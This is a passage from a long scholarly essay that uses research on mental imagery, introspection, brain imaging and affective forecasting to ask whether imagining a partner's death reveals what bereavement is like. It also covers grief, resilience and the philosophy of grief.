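Other evidence suggests that imagery is less essential. Therapists sometimes treat a fear by having patients imagine what they are afraid of until the fear weakens. Monzel, Agren and colleagues (2025), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, tried this with people who have aphantasia and with two comparison groups, and concluded that thinking about the feared thing without picturing it is enough to weaken the fear. Emotional learning can evidently happen without images, even if images make people react more strongly. Emily Holmes and Andrew Mathews found this stronger reaction in 2005, when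 they asked volunteers either to imagine unpleasant situations or to think about the same descriptions in words. Those who imagined them became more anxious, as *Emotional Mental Imagery* and later reviews point out.

Most of this research is about fear, partly because fear is easy to cause and measure. Loss is much harder to study because researchers cannot cause volunteers to be bereaved. *The heart's eye* (2025) is a little closer to the woman's case because it examines how imagery affects romantic feeling. It describes mental images as evoking emotions almost as powerfully as real events do. That may be true of picturing an embrace, which the woman could have enjoyed many times, but it is less obviously true of imagining a bereavement she has never experienced.

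Scientists have scanned the brains of bereaved people, but have seldom compared them with people imagining a loss. Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco describe what may have been the first brain-scanning experiment with bereaved people, in which eight recently bereaved women saw photographs of the person who had died or of a stranger, along with words that were neutral or related to their grief. The grief-related pictures and words produced strong but very brief bodily responses, and activated regions that are also active in remembering, visual imagery and emotion generally. A later study found similar brain activity when bereaved people responded to material about the person who had died and about people who were still alive. This result might not help identify brain activity specific to grief. It may show only that thinking about a person we love has much in common whether or not the person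 is living, which would give the woman's argument some support if those thoughts were all there was to grief.

### How well people can report a feeling

To learn anything from her own feeling, the woman also has to notice correctly what it is like. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are often wrong about what their experiences are like, even while they are having them and attending to them.

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), Schwitzgebel asks readers to form an image of the front of their house. He asks whether they can keep the chimney and the front door vivid at the same time, or whether one fades as they attend to the other. He also asks whether the parts of the image have colours before readers think about what colours they should be. Many people are unsure, or give an answer and then doubt it, even while they have the image in mind. They can form the image again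 as often as they like, so forgetting doesn't explain their uncertainty.

Schwitzgebel's earlier paper *How Well Do We Know Our Own Conscious Experience?* (2002) discusses an 1880 study in which Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table. Some described images as clear as the real scene, while others, including several scientists, said they had no images at all. If people's imagery really varied so much, those with the clearest images should be far better at tasks that seem to need them, such as rotating a shape in the mind. Schwitzgebel reviewed a century of research, found no consistent advantage of this kind, and concluded that people's reports probably differ much more than their images do.

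He makes the same case about emotions. When his wife tells him he seems angry about having to do the dishes, he sincerely searches his mind, finds no anger and says so. But he thinks she is usually right, because she can read the anger in his face. If he can miss his own anger while looking for it, the woman can surely mistake dread for grief, especially after an hour of trying to feel grief.

One could reply that he was angry without *feeling* angry, so he made no mistake about his experience. A person can be angry all afternoon, or in love all year, without feeling it at every moment. This is plausible for some evenings at the sink, but it doesn't answer the questions about the house.

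Tim Bayne and Maja Spener argue that introspection is reliable about some things and unreliable about others, so its failures in hard cases do not discredit it everywhere. Schwitzgebel himself allows that people are rarely wrong about a severe pain or a bright colour directly in front of them. The woman can therefore trust her judgement that she felt bad and that the feeling was worse than boredom. It is harder for her to judge whether the feeling was closer to longing or to fear, and the comparison with grief depends on that judgement.

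The psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who debated these questions with Schwitzgebel in *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), thinks that how accurately people describe their experience depends greatly on the method used. He gives people a beeper that sounds at random times. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and he questions them carefully about it within a day or so. He distrusts people's generalizations about their experience but thinks they can learn to describe single moments well. The woman could follow his advice by writing down what she felt as she pictured the empty side of the bed, without drawing any conclusion about what bereavement is like. Schwitzgebel was less persuaded, because even a careful interviewer may lead people towards one description, and nobody can go back to the moment to check.

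Laboratory evidence is mixed. Dijkstra and Fleming found that people who gave their images higher ratings were also more likely to mistake them for real stripes, which is hard to explain if the ratings mean nothing. Braga's team found that activity in several brain regions followed people's reports of vividness. But *Visual imagination can influence visual perception* found no significant relation between people's scores on a standard vividness questionnaire and how far imagining a picture changed what they saw next. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* (2026) also found no significant relation between those scores and brain activity during imagery. Perhaps people rate a single image more accurately than their imagination in general, as Hurlburt would expect.

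Wicken's results also weaken Schwitzgebel's case from Galton. People who say they have no mental images respond differently to frightening stories than people who say they have them, and they could hardly fake a steady level of skin conductance. So extreme differences in what people report can reflect real differences between them. But this supports only a coarse report that someone has images or has none. It gives little support to a report that one sad feeling has the same quality as another, which is what the woman would need.

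### What overlap can show about sameness

Brain scans or bodily measurements would help if they could settle what introspection cannot. Skin conductance is the weakest of these measures because it rises with excitement and surprise as well as fear. If the woman's skin response had matched a widow's exactly, it would show that both were aroused, possibly by quite different feelings.

Activity in the same brain region is weak evidence that an imagined feeling resembles a felt one. Krishnan and colleagues note that the anterior insula and the nearby cingulate region are among the most frequently active areas in more than 3,500 imaging studies of all kinds. Parts of the cingulate region thought to be related to pain can become active even in people who have been unable to feel pain since birth. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* reports the suspicion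 that seen and felt pain share only general features, such as arousal or unpleasantness. Imagined and felt grief might likewise share unpleasantness and little else.

A detailed pattern of brain activity is better evidence if it meets the conditions Krishnan and colleagues set. It should strengthen and weaken with the feeling, be absent during other feelings, and appear in every variety of the feeling. Researchers have a fairly good candidate for bodily pain but none for grief. If Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco are right that grief is a process that can include almost any emotion, researchers will not find one, because such a process has no single pattern.

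Brain patterns that seem to mark an emotion may appear even when the person isn't feeling it. *More than labels* (2024) describes scans of people processing emotion words, with no attempt to make them emotional. The resulting patterns strikingly resembled those from earlier studies in which people had felt emotions, although the study did not compare the two directly. A match between the woman's scan and a widow's might therefore mean that both were thinking about grief. *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions* (2025) found that recognising an emotion and feeling it overlapped in several brain areas, but that feeling it came with more activity in the prefrontal cortex, the thalamus and parts of the cerebellum. This difference could help to show whether the woman felt anything, but her tears had already shown that she did.

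Differences between scans are hard to interpret too. Even if every difference in feeling involves a difference in the brain, two brain states can differ without any difference in feeling. The title of *Aesthetic experiences across visual perception and mental imagery* describes seen and imagined art as "behaviorally indistinguishable, neurally distinct". Krishnan's patterns could likewise differ partly because only one group of trials involved looking at photographs.

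Krishnan and colleagues built their pattern for imagined pain by finding brain activity that predicted how people rated it. Those people gave the imagined injuries and the painful heat similar ratings, although only the heat physically hurt them. If people use the rating scale differently for imagined and felt pain, similar ratings may not mean similar experiences, and a pattern based on those ratings has the same limitation.

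Brain evidence is not circular just because it is first checked against people's reports. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with obvious differences between hot and cold, then used them to correct judgements about lukewarm water. Similarly, a brain pattern that matched reports of strong, unmistakable feelings could help researchers judge doubtful ones. To study grief, researchers could scan people with terminally ill partners as they imagined the death, and scan them again some months after it. They could then compare each person's imagined grief with that same person's later grief, and ask at each scan what the person felt. But the second scan would capture only minutes of a grief that lasts for months, and by then participants might not remember the first well enough to say whether it had felt the same.

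## How well people predict what they and others will feel

When the woman in the armchair concluded that she knew what bereavement would be like, she was partly predicting how she would feel. Psychologists call this affective forecasting. They test it by asking people how they expect to feel after an event and comparing the answers with how people feel once it has happened. Most of the events studied are much milder than a death, but the results show several ways an evening of imagining could mislead her.

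### Predicting a feeling by simulating it

The philosopher Alvin Goldman describes how a person can predict what she would feel in a situation. She pretends to be in it, with the beliefs and wishes she would have there. She then lets the mental processes that normally produce her emotions and decisions run on these pretend states, and takes the result as her prediction instead of acting on it. She needs no theory of grief to do this, just as an engineer can find out how a wing behaves by testing a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel rather than by calculation. She can also predict someone else's feelings by pretending to be in that person's situation and attributing the result to them.

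Adam Smith had a similar idea in the eighteenth century. *Changing Places*, a paper on how people judge each other's emotions, quotes his argument that we cannot directly sense what another man feels, and can form an idea of his sensations only by imagining "what would be our own, if we were in his case".

The woman imagined her partner's death and cried, but what she imagined may have been incomplete or wrong. *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief* (Cholbi, 2018) lists facts that shape an episode of grief, including the bereaved person's temperament and values, their attachment to the person who died, their earlier griefs, the circumstances of the death and any other strains at the time. The woman knows her own temperament, but she had to make up the death. She pictured a call from the hospital, which suggests a sudden death, and she might have felt something quite different if she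 had pictured nursing her partner for two years. People tend to forget that the version of an event they have in mind is only one of many. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) points out that "going blind" can mean losing one's sight slowly or losing it while rescuing a child from a burning house.

Her present state could also have affected the result. Goldman holds that a good simulator has to keep her own actual beliefs and feelings out of the simulation, and people often fail to. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists a related error, projection bias, in which people overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. If the woman loves having visitors now, she may imagine wanting them after the funeral, when she would actually want them to leave.

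She may also have stopped the simulation too soon. Gilbert and colleagues describe someone who wonders how he would feel a week after losing his job. He first imagines crawling under his desk to weep, then adjusts for the passage of time by supposing he would eventually go home and make popcorn. People who predict this way usually adjust too little. The woman learned at best how she might react on the first evening, and would still have to guess how she would feel months later.

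### What people usually get right

Wilson and Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting* (2003) divides a prediction about a feeling into four parts: whether it will be pleasant or unpleasant, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People usually get the first part right. In a staged dating game, students competed for a hypothetical date. Everyone who made a prediction expected to feel better after winning than after losing, and the winners did feel better on average. The woman can be at least as confident that bereavement would feel bad.

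People often predict the right emotion too. Robinson and Clore asked people to read descriptions of pictures and predict on twenty scales how they would react to seeing them. The predictions generally agreed with the reactions of people who saw the pictures. For example, the readers expected a snarling wolf to frighten them more than a kissing couple would, and a filthy toilet to disgust them more than the wolf would.

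Woodzicka and LaFrance found an exception, in which people predicted the wrong emotion. They described a job interview to women and asked how they would feel if the interviewer asked them sexually harassing questions. The women expected to feel mainly anger and very little fear. Women who went through the interview felt mainly fear, and relatively few reported anger. Wilson and Gilbert suspect that people name the wrong emotion mostly because they miss the nuances of complicated social situations. For example, a woman imagining the interview at home may forget how much she would want the job.

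Bereavement includes many complicated social situations. A bereaved woman might expect to feel sad at the first dinner with her partner's mother after his death, and instead feel mostly resentful, or guilty about enjoying the food. Wilson and Gilbert also suspect that people overlook mixed feelings, as when students imagine graduation as all pride and forget that they will be sad to leave their friends. They admit there is little evidence for this so far. In the studies of pictures and dates, people's predictions were about as complex as their reactions.

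The evidence is stronger for distant events. Liberman and colleagues asked people to imagine a good day. People included some annoyances, such as a chemistry test, when the day was tomorrow, but made it good throughout when it was a year away. The woman had no reason to expect her partner to die soon, so she may have imagined a bereavement that was sad throughout.

### A breakup, a career setback and a lost election

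People are less accurate about how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. Gilbert and colleagues compared predictions with reports in three everyday settings, each time asking people to rate how happy they were, or would be, in general on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Event | Time after the event | Average prediction | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of a relationship | about two months | 3.89 | 5.42 |
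| Denial of tenure | first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Denial of tenure | years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Defeat of one's candidate | one month | 4.07 | 5.33 |

The first row comes from a survey of 532 students. Those who had never been through a breakup predicted that they would be much less happy after one than recently separated students actually were. The recently separated students were no less happy than those who had never separated. But the study compared different people, and Gilbert and colleagues point out that students who take rejection badly may cling to their partners or avoid relationships. Some of the separated students had presumably wanted their relationships to end.

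The second study avoids that last problem, because almost nobody wants to be refused tenure (a permanent university post). But only seven of the people who replied had been refused it in the previous five years, and an average of so few people could easily be misleading.

In the third study, the same people made the predictions and reported the feelings. Researchers asked 57 voters outside a Texas polling station in 1994 how they would feel if George W. Bush became governor, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month after he won. His opponent's supporters were happier, and thought better of Bush, than they had predicted. His performance as governor could not explain their better opinion of him, because he had not yet taken office.

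Predictions about good events were much more accurate. For instance, students without a partner correctly predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship. This suggests that people overestimate future sorrows more than future joys, rather than exaggerating both equally.

### Why bad feelings fade sooner than people expect

Gilbert and colleagues attribute this difference to what they call the psychological immune system. People rationalise and reinterpret bad events until the events hurt less, for example by deciding that a former fiancé was never right for them. They do little of this with good events. People mostly rationalise without noticing, and it may stop working if they notice. They therefore don't account for it when they predict their feelings, an error the researchers call immune neglect.

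To test this, the researchers had students apply for a small paid job by answering questions through a microphone. Some applicants believed that one business student would decide, using fairly irrelevant questions. Others believed that three would decide, using relevant questions, and would reject them only if all three agreed. The applicants predicted how they would feel if they didn't get the job, and then the researchers told all of them that they had been rejected.

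On a ten-point scale, both groups had expected to be about two points less happy ten minutes after being rejected. Applicants rejected by the panel were 1.26 points less happy, while those rejected by the single student were, on average, exactly as happy as when they arrived. One person who asked silly questions is easier to dismiss than a panel, but the applicants had not foreseen that this would help them.

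In another of the experiments, women students read an invented newspaper story about a baby who suffocated when a playpen collapsed. In one version, the babysitter had forgotten to fasten the lock and was watching soap operas. In the other, she had fastened it and left the room for only two minutes. Other students, who read short summaries, predicted that either full story would raise their fear and worry by more than two points on a nine-point scale. Fear and worry rose by 0.12 points among those who read the full careless version and by 1.34 among those who read the other. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that readers who can blame someone for a tragedy find it easier to keep believing that the world is fair.

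Blame may not explain the whole difference, because the two stories also differed in other ways. The baby in the careless version was severely brain-damaged and had only two or three years to live, and his parents were poorer. Only 29 people read the full stories. People can also stop thinking about a stranger's baby much more easily than about their own.

Immune neglect, the failure to foresee how one's own ways of coping will ease distress, may matter less for grief than for being turned down for a job. A rejected applicant can decide that she never wanted the work, but few widows can console themselves that way. They may still come to see the death as a release from pain, or feel proud of having coped, and a woman who only imagines her husband's death probably does not foresee either.

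Gilbert and colleagues describe another cause, which applies to grief more directly. A mother asked how she would feel seven years after the death of her youngest child will probably think only about the death. She will not consider her other child's part as a dancing banana in the school play, or an important new project at work. Considering them would seem perverse, but they would affect how she felt. Psychologists call this neglect of other events focalism. The woman in the armchair was especially prone to it because she had set the evening aside to think about a death.

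The Happier Lives Institute also lists the "region-beta paradox", the tendency of intense feelings to fade more quickly than mild ones. One explanation is that people work harder to overcome severe distress. A widow in despair may ring her sister or see a doctor, while someone mildly lonely may put up with it for years. If this applies to grief, the woman should not assume that the worst parts of bereavement would last longest.

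### Whether the questions create the error

Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the apparent exaggeration in people's predictions comes from how researchers word their questions. People asked how happy they would be after losing an election take the question to be about the election. When researchers ask them a month later how happy they are in general, they answer about their whole lives. Levine and colleagues found that people predicted the strength of their feelings much better when both questions were about the event.

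Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias was "alive and well" and that their critics had overlooked much of the evidence. Gilbert and colleagues had already answered a similar objection in 1998, arguing that someone who fails to realise how seldom she will think about an event is mistaken about her future, however the question is worded. They had also designed the job-applicant experiment partly to meet this objection, because applicants would not forget a rejection within ten minutes.

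Some evidence comes from people's choices rather than rating scales. In one version of the dating game, the researchers offered people what they described as a herbal drug to improve their mood. People asked to imagine that they had lost chose a larger dose than people who had actually lost.

Levine's objection is still useful because it separates two things the woman might want to predict. Three years after her partner's death, thinking about it might hurt as much as she had imagined, but she might think about it much less often. She would then have correctly predicted how the memory would feel, but not how happy she would be.

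Researchers often measure feelings only once. If people feel better after a month than they predicted, they may have overestimated either how bad they would feel at first or how long they would take to recover. Wilson and Gilbert therefore replaced the term "durability bias" with "impact bias", which covers both mistakes.

### Pain that people underestimate

People can also expect a bad experience to hurt less than it does. Loran Nordgren and colleagues studied this in 2011 with a computer game in which participants threw a ball back and forth with two computer-controlled players they believed were people. Some participants received a third of the throws, and others only a tenth. Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011) describes the five experiments.

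People whom the other players had mostly ignored in a game rated social rejections, such as not being invited to a party, as more unpleasant than other participants did. They did not rate events involving disappointment, anger or fear as more unpleasant. In a second experiment, the researchers told some players that they had done badly on an intelligence test. This did not make rejection seem worse to them, so a bad mood alone does not explain the result. People seem to appreciate a particular kind of pain better while they are feeling it. Psychologists call the failure to appreciate it as well at other times an empathy gap.

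In a third experiment, people watched someone else play. They underestimated how much being left out hurt the player if they believed they were on a different team from the player, but not if they believed they were on the same team. In the fourth, a week after being left out, players remembered their mood as better than they had reported at the time. In the fifth, middle-school teachers who had just been left out of the game judged the bullying of a pupil to be more painful, and wanted harsher punishment for the bully, than teachers who had not.

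These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Gilbert and colleagues, because the two groups mostly studied different things. Nordgren asked how unpleasant an experience is while it is happening, and many of Gilbert's questions were about how people feel weeks or years later. With her partner safe in the next room, the woman may underestimate how bad the first week would be, as Joan Didion thought people do, and also overestimate how miserable she would be in the third year. Still, results from a ball game are weak evidence about bereavement.

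### Putting oneself in another person's place

The woman might also use her imagination to understand a friend whose husband has died. Most people think this helps. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described some of their experiments to 336 people, and about two-thirds expected participants who put themselves in another person's shoes to judge that person more accurately.

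The first fifteen experiments used standard tests, such as naming the emotion in a photograph of a face or telling a real smile from a false one. The researchers told some participants to adopt the perspective of the person they saw and gave others no such instruction. The first group took longer and said they had tried harder to adopt the other person's perspective, but they did slightly worse overall. In one experiment, they named 17.9 of 24 facial emotions correctly, compared with 19.1 in the other group. The difference was not consistent across experiments, and in one test of false smiles the first group did better.

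A photograph may give people too little information to imagine a stranger's perspective, so Eyal and colleagues ran nine further experiments with couples, or with strangers who had just had a conversation. Participants predicted each other's opinions or how much the other would like various activities, films, jokes and works of art. Imagining the other person's perspective again did not improve accuracy, and by one of three measures it made predictions slightly less accurate. Whatever their instructions, participants greatly overestimated how many answers they had got right.

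Taking another perspective did help with one task. Participants read about a girl who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside, after which her sister moves it to a red one. Those who tried to take the girl's point of view were less likely to expect her to look in the red container, because they had stopped assuming that she knew what they knew. But setting aside one's own view helps only if that view is misleading, and doing so does not provide better information. Married people often share tastes, so they can sometimes predict each other best by assuming that their partner agrees with them.

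In the last experiment, people became more accurate when they talked to the other person, but again not when they imagined that person's perspective. Eyal and colleagues conclude that people need to learn another person's perspective from that person instead of only imagining it.

Participants who received no special instructions may have imagined the other person's perspective anyway, as people often do. The experiments therefore show that telling people to do this does not help, but they leave open whether people could judge what others feel without using imagination. They also tested ordinary people who tried for only minutes, whereas Kind's claims are about skilled imagination. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that the woman could find out how her friend feels by trying harder on her own.

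### Relying on someone who has been through it

Other people's reports can also help people predict their own feelings. Gilbert et al. (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, asked women students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and profile. Others learned only how much a stranger had enjoyed her date with him, and their predictions were far more accurate. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted their reactions to a peer's evaluation, had a similar result.

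According to Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), both groups of women thought the photograph and profile would be more useful than another woman's report, and said they would prefer to have them for their next date. Someone who has pictured a death in detail may likewise trust what she imagined over a few plain remarks from a widow, although testimony is often the better guide.

How much a widow's report would help depends on how similar the two women's grief would be. The students in the experiment were judging a date with the same man, but the two women would be grieving different people. Harvard Magazine reports that Daniel Gilbert, one of the researchers, predicts that two people chosen at random would rank all human experiences in almost the same order. He grants, though, that the method works badly where people's reactions vary widely. Two people would probably both rank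 the death of a partner near the bottom, but they could still differ a great deal in how long they grieved and which parts they found hardest.

Gilbert adds that the report must be recent, because "people are very poor at remembering how happy they were". The players who misremembered their mood after only a week are evidence for this. The woman may therefore learn more about the early months from someone widowed last spring than from her grandmother, who was widowed thirty years ago. Her grandmother can tell her more about the later years.

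People who have overcome a hardship may also be less sympathetic to others who are struggling with it. In a 2015 paper, Rachel Ruttan and colleagues compared how people taking part in an icy lake plunge felt about a man who had backed out at the last minute. Those who had already jumped felt less compassion for him than those who had yet to jump did. In other studies, people who had overcome unemployment or bullying were harder on someone who was failing to cope with the same thing. Ruttan and colleagues suggest that people forget how hard the experience was but remember that they got through it.

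A swimmer may remember the cold well and still despise a man who avoided it, so a lack of compassion doesn't show that the swimmer has forgotten. But if the suggested explanation is right, people who have been through a hardship can be confident that they know what it is like even when they no longer remember the worst of it well. A woman who recovered quickly from her husband's death may tell a newly widowed neighbour "I know how you feel" and then wonder why the neighbour is still in bed at noon.

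### How people fare after a partner's death

Bereavement would be the best test of whether people overestimate how much they will grieve, but it requires predictions from people whose partners later die. Researchers have more often tracked changes in people's mood and health. George Bonanno and colleagues published one of the best-known of these studies in 2002. Interviewers met about two hundred older people while their husbands or wives were alive, then saw them again six and eighteen months after the death. Nearly half showed little depression at any point. About one in six became depressed after the death and remained so. Roughly a tenth had been depressed beforehand and improved afterwards, some of them perhaps because an illness or an unhappy marriage had ended.

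Bonanno and colleagues began their interviews before the death, so they could distinguish people made depressed by bereavement from people who were already depressed. Their study shows that many people cope better than one might fear. But a widow who isn't depressed may still long for her husband every evening, so the study doesn't show how people's grief felt or whether they had expected it to feel that way.

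Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar have challenged the idea that most people are resilient. They showed that estimates of resilience depend heavily on the assumptions in the statistical models used to sort people into groups, and also on what researchers measure. Someone may soon be as satisfied with life as before but have worse health or fewer happy moments. When Infurna and Luthar looked at several such measures together, far fewer widowed people did well on all of them. So the woman should not conclude from this research that she would probably be fine.

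Many people recover sooner than they would have expected, and the philosopher Dan Moller argues that this gives them a reason for regret. As Cholbi explains Moller's reasoning, emotions are part of how people perceive value, so a widower who no longer feels his wife's death has stopped perceiving how much she mattered and has lost some insight into his own condition. Moller does not take recovery as proof that the bereaved never cared.

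Cholbi agrees that there can be something to regret but thinks Moller misidentifies what it is. Cholbi sees grief as more like paying attention to something over a long time than like a perception that informs us at once, such as hearing water sizzle and learning that the kettle has boiled over. Suffering is only one part of grief, along with anger, anxiety and sometimes joy. Through these feelings, the bereaved person works out how to continue a relationship that cannot go on as before. Cholbi quotes C. S. Lewis, who wrote that bereavement follows marriage as naturally as autumn follows summer.

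On this account, how soon the pain stops is not enough to show whether a recovery is regrettable. One widow may feel much better by spring because she has come to understand what her marriage meant to her and what she wants to keep of it. Another may feel better because she has worked every weekend and avoided thinking about her husband. Cholbi would say that only the second has reason for regret, and that she should regret how she grieved, which was partly her own doing.

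This is a good answer to anyone who would judge a widow's love by her score on a happiness scale, but it does not fully resolve Moller's worry. The first widow may be able to explain exactly what her husband meant to her yet feel nothing when she does so, and it is natural to think she has lost something.

Moller's worry also suggests why people might overestimate their grief. Most of us, as Cholbi says, hope that others will grieve for us. If the woman predicted that she would be content again within six months, she might feel disloyal, while predicting lasting misery would reassure her that she loves her partner. Gilbert and colleagues likewise note that people sometimes make predictions because of how doing so makes them feel now.

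### Predicting a feeling and knowing its quality

People who know what a feeling is like can still predict it badly. Nordgren mentions women who have given birth several times, plan to do without pain relief, and change their minds once they are in full labour. Poor forecasts are therefore weak evidence for the experience condition, since having had an experience does not reliably prevent them.

The women who best predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date knew only another woman's rating of the man. Like a doctor who forecasts a widow's recovery from other patients' records, they could make the prediction with no idea what it would be like to sit across from him.

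Lewis once included the ability to predict one's own behaviour by imaginative experiment among the abilities that make up knowing what an experience is like. The research shows that people are rather bad at related predictions, even about familiar experiences such as disappointment. Either this ability is less central than Lewis suggested, or many people know less about their own feelings than they think. The research also complicates Paul's argument that people cannot tell how good or bad a new kind of experience will be for them, because they often misjudge familiar kinds too, so novelty cannot be the only obstacle.

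The harassing interview comes closest to testing whether people know what a feeling is like, because the women predicted the wrong emotion. But they had presumably felt both anger and fear before and knew what each was like, so they were wrong only about which one the interview would cause.

Strength and length are easier to separate from quality in some experiences than in others. The taste of durian is the same whether it lasts for a second or a minute. Cholbi argues that with grief, even the order of the parts can affect what it is like. Suppose the woman imagines a year of unbroken misery, when the misery would actually come in bursts, with work, meals and a niece's school play in between. She might correctly imagine how each burst would feel but not what it would be like to live through the year.
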